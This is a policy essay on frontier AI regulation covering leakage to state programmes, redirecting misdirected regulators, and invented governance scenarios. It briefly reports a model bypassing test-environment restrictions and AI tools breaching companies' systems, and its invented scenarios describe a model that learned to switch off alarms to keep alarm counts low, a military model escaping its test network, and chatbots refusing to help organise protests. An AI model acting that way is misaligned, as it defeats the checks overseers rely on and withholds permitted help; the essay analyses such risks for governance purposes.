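1. Strict civilian rules change where developers work, or for whom.
2. Programmes outside the rules can absorb the work.
3. Those programmes are so much more dangerous that the move outweighs whatever the rules achieve.

Environmental rules provide a long record for testing the first premise. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) compared American counties under strict air-quality rules with counties under milder ones. Over 15 years, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of that work probably moved to counties with milder rules, which would make the national loss smaller.

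Moving abroad is harder. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the same air-quality law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, offer one explanation for such modest effects: the most polluting industries also tend to be the hardest to move.

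An AI company can send its code and data to another continent in hours, but it also needs a data centre there, with enormous amounts of electricity and tens of thousands of advanced chips. The United States has controlled exports of these chips since 2022.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. This concentration developed before any frontier AI law took effect, so the laws can't explain it. Electricity supply and speed of construction seem to matter more. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI put a huge training cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time.

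Developers build abroad when the terms are good. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing campus in Abu Dhabi, which has plentiful energy and a government with money to invest. They weren't trying to avoid American frontier rules, because none were in force. But the project shows that a developer could move a large training run offshore if rules at home became burdensome enough.

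Whether a developer can escape a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. INNOQ's *Article 2* explains that the EU AI Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based. In *Brussels 2031*, a laboratory moves its training to Montreal, but in reality it would still have to comply with the Act for every model it sold in Europe.

Few large companies want to give up a market to avoid its rules. Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. OpenAI changed ChatGPT rather than stay out of Italy. Companies do sometimes hold products back. In 2024 Meta still built a new model but kept it from European users, blaming unpredictable regulation.

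Regulators can use access to a large market as leverage over companies that sell there, but not over a company that trains a model for its own use and sells nothing. A national limit on training would therefore probably drive more development abroad than a rule on sales would, unless the other countries with enough chips and electricity adopted it too. The evidence for the first premise is weak for the rules now in force.

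### What state programmes can absorb

The US government was using a great deal of frontier AI by late 2026, but most of it came from private companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models. OpenAI's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, far less than the cost of the largest developers' billion-dollar training runs. The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

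The platform seems to lag behind what civilians can buy. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official describes using a paid Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, but it fits official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directed agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

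The largest civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the department counts 297 projects in the first year. The mission also relies on companies. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven of them promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip designer Nvidia.

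These programmes could hardly replace civilian developers, because they mostly depend on them. If strict rules slowed those developers, the Pentagon would have worse models to buy. Less is public about other countries, but China's armed forces may be in a similar position. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices had named DeepSeek's commercial models.

The US government is trying to become less dependent on any one company. The June memorandum lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products don't suit their security or mission needs. It also orders a plan for high-security computing centres that can run the next generation of AI systems. Absorption could become much easier once these centres exist.

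A government could also leave the work where it is and change only the contract. Suppose a law stopped companies from training models above some limit but exempted defence work. The defence ministry could then pay a company to train the same model with the same staff in the same building, and leakage could be close to 100%.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly a determined buyer can get around a restriction. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply chain risk and began to replace its models. By September 2026 the two sides were in court and, an official told Vincent, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

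The restriction was one company's policy rather than a law, and the use of AI moved rather than its development. The Pentagon also pushed Anthropic out, so the 90% isn't a true leakage rate. Still, work can evidently move quickly when several suppliers offer close substitutes. A law that bound all the suppliers would have been harder to get around, provided it had no defence exemption.

### Regulation or rivalry?

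There is little evidence that civilian AI rules caused these programmes to grow. The Pentagon signed its prototype agreements in 2025 and the White House announced the Genesis Mission that November, both before the first state frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. The federal government was also working to weaken state AI laws, so it would have had little need to avoid them by moving work into its own laboratories.

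Official statements mostly mention rivals. The June memorandum refers to keeping "technical overmatch against our adversaries" and notes that competitors are deploying their own military AI. It also criticises "undue bureaucracy", but the phrase refers to the rules that earlier administrations imposed on the government's own adoption of AI.

The same emphasis appears in the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces rules on AI companies. It must report within 120 days,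 or by about 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibility, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has no announced plan to train models.

Official motives for state programmes aren't always the real ones. But a leakage rate also requires a fall in the activity covered by the rules, and civilian frontier development has not visibly fallen. METR estimates that it has sped up at Anthropic. So far, state programmes seem to have grown alongside civilian ones because of rivalry and the technology's usefulness. This could change if a country limited civilian training while its rivals kept building.

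### Are state programmes more dangerous?

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial AI, which is subject to regulators, public opinion and worries about liability, with state AI, which operates in secrecy, answers to national commanders and tolerates more risk in critical applications. This is a conceptual contrast rather than a finding, and commercial developers also keep secrets, including unreleased models. Still, the contrast gives some reason to expect a multiplier above one.

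State control could also lower the risk, because a state can vet staff, guard buildings and decide who uses a model. Barnett and Scher count central control of safeguards and limited proliferation among the advantages of a US national project, though they list an arms race among its drawbacks. The June memorandum requires testing before use and orders agencies to help willing companies with staff vetting and data-centre security. Civilian developers could therefore get much of this protection without handing their work over to the state.

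The multiplier probably differs from one risk to another.

| Risk | Why a state programme might be safer | Why it might be more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Vetted staff and guarded sites | It is a more attractive target for foreign spies |
| Misuse by criminals | The public can't use the model | Insiders may have a version with fewer safeguards |
| Loss of control | Officials can keep the model on isolated networks | Rivalry encourages haste, and the model may control weapons |
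| Abuse by the government | Law and the chain of command limit officials | No outside company can refuse a request |

An analyst who worries mainly about theft could reasonably use a multiplier below one, in which case the rule would be beneficial even with 100% leakage. An analyst who worries mainly about a government using AI against its own citizens might choose a very high one.

The memorandum itself illustrates this tension by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that switches off its model during a mission. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would also have to get officials' approval before fixing it.

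### What secrecy costs

Outsiders know little about the safeguards in military models, and what they do know can be hard to confirm. Biddle obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", but only after his publication, The Intercept, sued for the records. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract includes the phrase, and OpenAI says it rejected an earlier draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

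A low refusal rate isn't necessarily dangerous. A military doctor treating nerve-gas victims needs answers that a public chatbot might withhold. Outsiders would need to know which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove to judge whether its request was reasonable, and the released document is heavily redacted.

Civilian developers keep secrets too, but outsiders have more ways to challenge them. METR, for example, could publicly dispute Anthropic's risk report. An evaluator with a similar objection to a classified programme could raise it with cleared officials but not with other scientists, who might notice a mistake in the analysis. The June memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so the public can't read all of the policy.

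An older state programme shows that guards and security clearances can keep a laboratory's work secret without protecting the people who live nearby. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a weapons programme that the Soviet Union continued in secret after joining the treaty that banned biological weapons. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

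This is a single case from a dictatorship, and democracies have legislative committees, inspectors general and courts that can examine secret work. How useful these bodies are depends on whether they have technical staff and whether officials answer their questions. A committee with two AI specialists would struggle to check a programme that employed 500, even if all of them had the right clearance.

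## Whether misdirected capacity can be redirected

A legislature that finds its AI regulator working on the wrong risk can redirect it instead of abolishing it, by turning its staff, powers and budget to a different risk. The invented country's parliament, for example, could send 100 of its 600 inspectors to the developer of the stolen model.

This possibility supports a popular argument for setting up AI regulators before anyone knows which risks are largest: build them now and correct their aim later. The argument has four premises:

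1. Capacity built for one aim can serve another.
2. Someone with the authority to redirect the regulator will want to turn it towards a larger risk.
3. The change will come before the harm does.
4. People who gain from the present aim can't block the change.

### Which assets can move

The first premise is true of some of a regulator's assets and false of others.

| Asset | How easily it moves to a new risk |
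|---|---|
| Technical staff | Fairly easily. An engineer who tests models for bias can learn to test their hacking skills, though virology needs a specialist |
| Inspection powers | Easily, if the statute words them broadly. A right to enter a building and demand documents works for most hazards |
| Incident channels | Easily, once someone widens the definition of an incident |
| Access to developers | Easily. Secure computers and working relationships are useful for many kinds of test |
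| Statutory definitions | With difficulty, because the legislature usually has to amend them, as with compute thresholds |
| Certification industries | With difficulty. Auditors have paid for tools and training that fit the current rules |
| Professional habits | Slowly. People go on looking for the problems they trained to find |

Political scientists have studied how institutions change when nobody abolishes them. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), describe several routes, three of which matter most here:

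- **Conversion:** officials use an existing body or rule for a new purpose. A minister tells the inspectors of banking software to test frontier models under the powers they already have.
- **Layering:** legislators add new rules beside the old ones. Parliament keeps its rules on loan software and passes a new chapter on in-house models.
- **Drift:** a rule stays the same while the world changes around it. A statute on products for sale covers less of the danger each year as developers keep their best models in-house.

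Conversion and layering can redirect a misdirected institution, though drift can also misdirect one that was well aimed. Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where officials have a lot of discretion and opponents have little power to block them. They expect layering where opponents are strong and the rules leave little discretion, because adding a rule threatens fewer people than replacing one.

### The British and American AI institutes

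Both countries converted their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain had launched its institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the science and technology department (DSIT), lists four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: capabilities that criminals could misuse, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of control.

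On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change".

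Dropping one of four priorities is a fairly small change. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias through other programmes, and that Britain couldn't ignore risks from "the models themselves". British officials were evidently still testing for such risks in August 2026, when Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the safety institute's closer ties with defence, on the grounds that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into military systems.

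The American institute changed more. Its 2024 strategy started from the principle that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI's national security tests towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and doesn't mention loss of control. CAISI would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

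Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the core mission continuing under a new name.

CAISI's later work mostly supports MacKenzie. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People had expected CAISI to turn from safety to acceleration (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing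 as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI kept its access to developers when its aim changed, as expected from the first premise.

A month later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump gave part of the job to other agencies, ordering the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, reproduces his letter responding to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings.

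The US administration finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House hadn't released the framework.

The second premise is therefore only partly right. In both countries someone wanted to redirect the institute, but towards that government's priorities. People who worry most about weapons and cyberattacks will probably think the aim improved, while those who worry most about discrimination or loss of control have reason to think it got worse, at least in the United States.

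The two institutes were also unusually easy to redirect. Neither had a statute of its own at the time, so a minister could change its mandate with an announcement. Neither could compel a developer to do anything, so few companies had much reason to resist. A regulator with the power to fine and license companies would be harder to redirect.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act is close to the opposite case, because it is a long, detailed statute and amending it requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the Act took over three years to pass and warns that it will be difficult to amend.

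The first major amendment to the EU's AI Act took eight months. The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on 19 November. Negotiators agreed on a text in early May 2026 and wanted to adopt it before 2 August, when most of the high-risk rules were due to begin (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council, which represents the member states, also approved it, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

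The final text differs from the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, and by the present dates at the latest, but legislators made those dates fixed. They also gave companies two months less than proposed to begin watermarking AI-generated content, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. After a scandal involving Grok, they added the ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material.

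| Change in the final text | What it affects |
|---|---|
| High-risk rules start 16 months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI inside products | Timing |
| New ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Aim, which becomes wider |
| Features that only add convenience or improve performance no longer count as "safety components" | Aim, which becomes narrower |
| AI in machinery moves to the machinery rules | Mainly which law applies |
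| Companies must support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it | Stringency |
| More companies may process sensitive personal data to detect bias | Aim, with slightly more support for work on discrimination |
| The AI Office supervises more systems, except in areas such as policing, borders and finance | Capacity |

Regulating AI in machinery under the machinery rules instead of the AI Act may not be deregulation, even though it looks like it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, which should apply by August 2028. If the Commission does this properly, a robot arm will face much the same requirements as before.

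So the omnibus mainly changed timing. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, likewise describes the basic approach as intact and the main changes as deadlines and the division of authority. The Act's aim changed only slightly, and the new ban is a clear case of layering. The Centre for Future Generations had complained that the Act left out defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power, and the omnibus doesn't add them.

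The speed of the amendment gives some support to the third premise, but it was an easy test of the fourth because most companies were happy to get more time and few politicians wanted to defend nudification apps. Reassigning staff from high-risk systems to frontier models would create losers on both sides, including the developers under closer scrutiny and the groups that had campaigned for the high-risk rules.

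### Counter-terrorism and nuclear licensing

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) redirected itself on a large scale after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In May 2002 its director, Robert Mueller, announced the permanent transfer of 518 agents, most of them to counter-terrorism. About 400 came from drug investigations. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had opened 45% fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000.

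These figures show that the effort moved, but not how many attacks it prevented. They also show that redirecting effort leaves less for other work. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that the FBI was struggling to investigate financial fraud because it had moved so many agents to national security.

The timing counts against the third premise. The FBI had already made national security, including terrorism, its top priority in a 1998 strategic plan, but it didn't reassign its staff to match. The commission that investigated the attacks found that only about 1,300 agents were working on counter-terrorism on the day of the attacks. The bureau had the staff, the legal powers and a written plan, but it changed only after nearly 3,000 people had died.

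Nuclear licensing in the United States has been harder to redirect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had built its rules and expertise around large reactors cooled by ordinary water. In January 2019 Congress ordered it to write a framework suited to other designs. The staff's draft of March 2023 ran to about 1,200 pages, and critics complained that it would be harder to use than the existing rules. The commissioners ordered changes a year later and published a proposed rule in October 2024, almost six years after the law.

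Some of this may not have been resistance, since Congress had given the commission until the end of 2027 and writing safety rules for unfamiliar reactors takes time. Still, the contrast with the FBI fits the pattern of assets. Mueller could reassign agents under powers they already had, but the nuclear regulator had to replace detailed rules, and the people drafting the new rules had spent their careers working with the old ones.

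An AI regulator that needed six years to change its aim would be far too slow, since leading developers produce more capable models every few months. One that could reassign its staff by order might be fast enough, but only if its leaders acted on a warning before a disaster.

### Building early or waiting

The invented example with two risks can show how total harm depends on these premises. Here its losses are yearly. In one case, the country builds a strong regulator now but aims it entirely at the smaller risk. After five years, it either redirects 80% of the effort to the larger risk or never does. In the other case, the country waits five years to legislate, aims correctly from the start, and needs three more years to build the regulator. The table gives total harm over ten years.

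| Choice | Side costs as in the original example | Side costs a third as large |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, redirect after five years | 1,112 | 1,032 |
| Build now, never redirect | 1,240 | 1,160 |
| Wait, then build with the right aim | 1,157 | 1,141 |

With the original figure for side damage, building now is better on average only if the chance of redirection is above 65%. With the lower figure, a chance above 15% is enough, because the regulator does some good even while misdirected. So the argument for building early is strong for rules that do little damage, such as incident reporting, and weak for licences and bans.

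The comparison overstates the case for waiting by assuming that legislators will know the right aim in five years, although a country without a regulator would have less information about AI risks. It also ignores the auditors, lawyers and protected companies that a misdirected regime would create, all of whom could make redirection less likely, so it overstates the case for building early too.

The Centre for Future Generations makes a version of the case for waiting. It calls the AI Act an important step but thinks the Act risks being premature and could lock institutions into a path that doesn't fit how AI develops. It still wants governments to hire technical experts and make their procedures more flexible. These are the kinds of capacity that are easiest to redirect.

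Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that waiting has hidden drawbacks. Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that make software quicker to finish but harder to change later. Ramzanali and Lenhart say that a government builds up regulatory debt when it handles a new technology with laws written for other purposes and industries.

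The paper's main recent example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. The paper cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

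This is a good reply to the claim that a country without an AI law has no AI regulation. In an emergency, officials will use whatever powers they have. But it doesn't justify every early law, because a hasty statute can be a shortcut too. Ramzanali and Lenhart themselves think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now but will be incomplete, since the same large companies also control data, cloud computing and app stores. They want Congress to create an expert agency that covers safety testing, competition and data protection.

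Such an agency could move staff between risks without a new law, which would make conversion easier, but it would also have more opponents from the start. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### Designing for a change of aim

Legislators can make redirection easier when they write the original law, but most ways of doing this also help someone who wants to make the aim worse.

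| Design choice | How it helps | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review clause | Puts a change of aim on the agenda without a scandal | Companies lobby at every review to remove the duties they dislike |
| Broad power to demand information | Lets inspectors investigate a risk that legislators didn't foresee | Officials harass a critical company or collect its trade secrets |
| Power to amend technical details by decree | Avoids years of legislation | A government weakens the rules with little public debate |
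| Expiry date | Forces legislators to reconsider the whole law | Opponents can end a good law by doing nothing |

The EU already uses the first and third. In the omnibus, it cites the AI Act's review clause when explaining the ban on sexual deepfakes. The omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. This could remove pointless duplication, but the Commission will have to judge what counts as equal protection while under pressure from manufacturers.

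Broad information powers are probably the most valuable of the four. With them, the invented country's inspectors could have asked about the in-house model before anyone stole it, even without authority to restrict its use. A legislature could reduce abuse by requiring inspectors to give written reasons for each demand and letting companies challenge demands in court. Urgent requests would need a quicker procedure, or a developer could use the courts to delay an inspection until its next model was ready.

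Dividing authority also makes abuse harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Trump's June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors, while the government makes the final decision. This adds a step to each decision, but someone outside the NSA could then notice if the standard no longer identified dangerous models.

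A duty to publish would help too. If a statute had required CAISI to publish its evaluations, officials who wanted to stop publication would have had to persuade Congress to change the law. The statute would need an exception for details that could help an attacker. Officials could apply that exception too broadly, so the statute should at least require CAISI to disclose how many evaluations it withholds and which risks they cover.

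## Building the scenarios and spotting them early

A duty to publish helps only if outsiders know what to look for in the records. Knowing what to look for is harder when a regulator has several faults at once, because one fault can hide another.

Suppose a regulator's compute threshold covers 40% of the dangerous models. Its audits detect the danger in half of those models, and pressure from large companies stops it from acting on one finding in five. The regulator deals with 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16% of the dangerous models. That share would rise to 40% if it fixed only the threshold, 32% if it fixed only the audits, and 20% if it only resisted the pressure.

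This calculation assumes the faults are independent, but they often reinforce one another. Clean audits give legislators a reason to keep an old threshold, and a company whose newest models fall below the threshold has a reason to defend it.

Correcting an outdated proxy could also create a barrier to entry. According to EconoTimes, David Sacks warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect his own company more than most, because it trains its models unusually efficiently. Both could be right, since the lower threshold would cover many Claude models now and more small companies later.

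### Planning around assumptions

In the early 1990s the American research institute RAND developed a planning method for the US Army that starts from an existing plan rather than a forecast. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps, which the table applies to a frontier AI law.

| Step | Example for a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations |
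|---|---|
| Identify the important assumptions | The most capable models take at least 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Find the vulnerable ones | More efficient training could make this false within a few years |
| Define signposts | More than two of the ten most capable models fall below the threshold |
| Define shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true | Lower the threshold every year |
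| Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure | Let the regulator designate dangerous models below the threshold |

A later book with the same title, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses a dinner date to explain the last two steps. Having an unreliable car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

Planners look for hedging actions by writing a scenario in which an important assumption has already failed. Dewar argues that such scenarios are automatically relevant to the organisation's own plan, whereas scenarios from outside consultants often aren't. Each of the three scenarios of misdirected governance below begins with a failed assumption, and a fourth describes a well-aimed regime for contrast. All four are invented, and none is a forecast.

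### Invented scenario: the safety certificate

*The failed assumption is that a certified developer's most dangerous models have passed an audit.*

In 2027, a large country adopts a frontier AI law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The country's three leading AI developers welcome the law and ask for outside evaluators and permission to coordinate on safety.

**2028.** A government committee writes the audit standard. Hardly anyone outside the three companies has run such tests, so their employees fill most of the seats, and the standard closely resembles what the companies already do. Each developer whose covered models pass receives a certificate. Banks, hospitals and ministries begin to buy AI only from certified companies. A start-up with an excellent model trained on 3 × 10²⁵ operations can't get a certificate, because auditors examine only models above the threshold, so it sells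 itself to one of the three companies.

**2029.** The leaders' own new models now need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Each company keeps one old, large model on sale, mainly to renew its certificate. Officials recommend a lower threshold, but the companies say this would hurt small firms, and legislators see no urgency because the audits are clean.

The regulators look most successful in 2030, when every covered model passes for the third year running and foreign officials visit to copy the system.

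**2031.** One developer puts a newer, unaudited model in charge of maintaining the computers it rents to customers. In training, the developer had rewarded the model for keeping the number of alarms low, and it had learned to switch them off. A fault spreads unnoticed, and hospitals in eleven cities lose access to their records for four days.

The starting point resembles what Dario Amodei requested in September 2026. Much of that was already law in Europe, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. The weakest step is probably the buyers' behaviour, because a careful hospital would ask which models a certificate covers, and one well-publicised refusal to buy might be enough to get the threshold changed.

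### Invented scenario: the careful country

*The failed assumption is that keeping AI out of sensitive uses keeps the public safe from AI.*

In 2027, two patients die after following a chatbot's medical advice. Parliament bans AI from medicine, therapy and schools, and provides no procedure for approving a product later.

In 2028, the country's leading developer loses a third of its domestic income. The defence ministry, which is exempt from the law, offers it a large contract, and the developer moves its best engineers to the new work. It rents a data centre abroad for the rest of its model training.

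In 2029, complaints about chatbots are down 80% and inspectors have closed 400 illegal services, so the regulator looks successful. Software that could have detected 900 cancers a year at an early stage is still illegal, but nobody has complained about the ban.

In January 2031, a military model built to find weaknesses in foreign networks escapes from its test network during an exercise and shuts down part of the country's own power grid. The AI regulator first learns of the model from the defence ministry's apology.

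The weakest step here is from the bans to the military contract. Schools and clinics are a small part of the AI market, so a real developer would probably lose much less than a third of its income, and the ministry might have wanted the model anyway. If so, the bans would still have kept the regulator busy while the danger grew, even though they didn't cause it.

Secrecy also requires a suitable exemption. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act can cover models a company never releases, so keeping a model off the market may not exempt it in Europe.

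The other steps are easier to believe. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, a model anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Hiding a training run may also be getting easier. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low compute figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

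### Invented scenario: the stability office

*The failed assumption is that officials will use safety powers only for safety.*

In 2027, AI agents break into the computers of a country's grid operator without causing a blackout. With the opposition's support, parliament creates an AI safety office that can register models, demand data and suspend services.

In 2028, shortly before an election, ministers add "large-scale manipulation of the public" to the incidents that developers must report. The office decides what counts as manipulation. Developers can't predict its decisions, so they train their chatbots to refuse to help anyone organise a protest.

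**2029.** The office discovers that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen, and blocks the model's release. The office looks successful and deserves the credit.

**2030.** The office suspends a chatbot that opposition volunteers use to coordinate their campaign, and it classifies the evidence. The courts defer to the office, partly because it was right about the pathogen.

In 2031, the government postpones an election by a year, citing an AI threat that only the office can assess. The office's incident statistics have no category for such a postponement.

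An analyst who ranks pathogens far above all other risks might call this office well directed. One who gives much weight to concentration of power would say it reduced one catastrophic risk and increased another. The scenario also depends on weak courts. If judges with security clearance had examined the evidence in 2030, the government might have had to restore the chatbot and hold the election on time.

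### Invented contrast: a well-aimed regime

Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in a late 2026 essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The invented regime borrows the first three and adds some protections against misuse of the regulator's powers.

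In 2027, a country requires tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including in-house models, and the results determine what further duties apply. A team with security clearance tests the military's models. The state assigns auditors to developers and pays the auditors from a central fund. The regulator has no power over political content and must publish how many evaluations it withholds.

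**2028.** It delays a harmless model by four months. The developer sues and wins, and the regulator shortens the test.

**2029.** Auditors find an in-house model that switches off alarms, and its developer retrains it before giving it any real work.

**2030.** A scheduled review concludes that hacking has become a larger risk than expected. The regulator moves a third of its staff to it.

**2031.** Nothing dramatic has happened, and newspapers ask why the country needs 300 inspectors.

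This regulator loses a court case, admits a misjudgement and has no famous success, so it may look worse in 2031 than the one with the certificates did in 2030.

It would also be hard to build. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated 13 things a government might need to do in a crisis, such as containing a model. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that could do only some of them might fail completely. The ratings are preliminary and come from a small team.

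The work would not be finished in 2031 either. Convergence Analysis points out that a constant 1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century, so a good regime has to keep lowering the risk.

### What makes a good signpost

A signpost is an observable event or number that shows an assumption is weakening. Dewar and colleagues want it to be unambiguous, and genuine in the sense that nobody has arranged it to mislead.

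Ambiguity is usually the harder problem. One US Army plan assumed that the Army would keep a leading role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations intervened in a conflict instead, that would be evidence against the assumption, but Dewar and colleagues think that even three such cases out of four would not settle the matter. Planners have to collect signs for and against an assumption and judge what combination is enough.

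The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found clearer signs. It was considering an expensive gas platform whose profits depended on high European gas prices, and a thaw with the Soviet Union could lower those prices. Its planners imagined what a reforming Soviet government would look like and identified possible leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist. In 1985 Gorbachev made that economist his chief adviser, which was hard to dismiss as a coincidence because the planners had already named both men.

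An observer of AI regulation can follow the same procedure: state the assumption, say what would show it failing, and set the warning level before looking at the data. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the test afterwards. For example, the extra refusals that Liu and colleagues found for political requests set in China were 62 percentage points with English prompts but only about 20 with Chinese ones. An observer with a warning level of 30 points could reach either conclusion by choosing the language after seeing the results.

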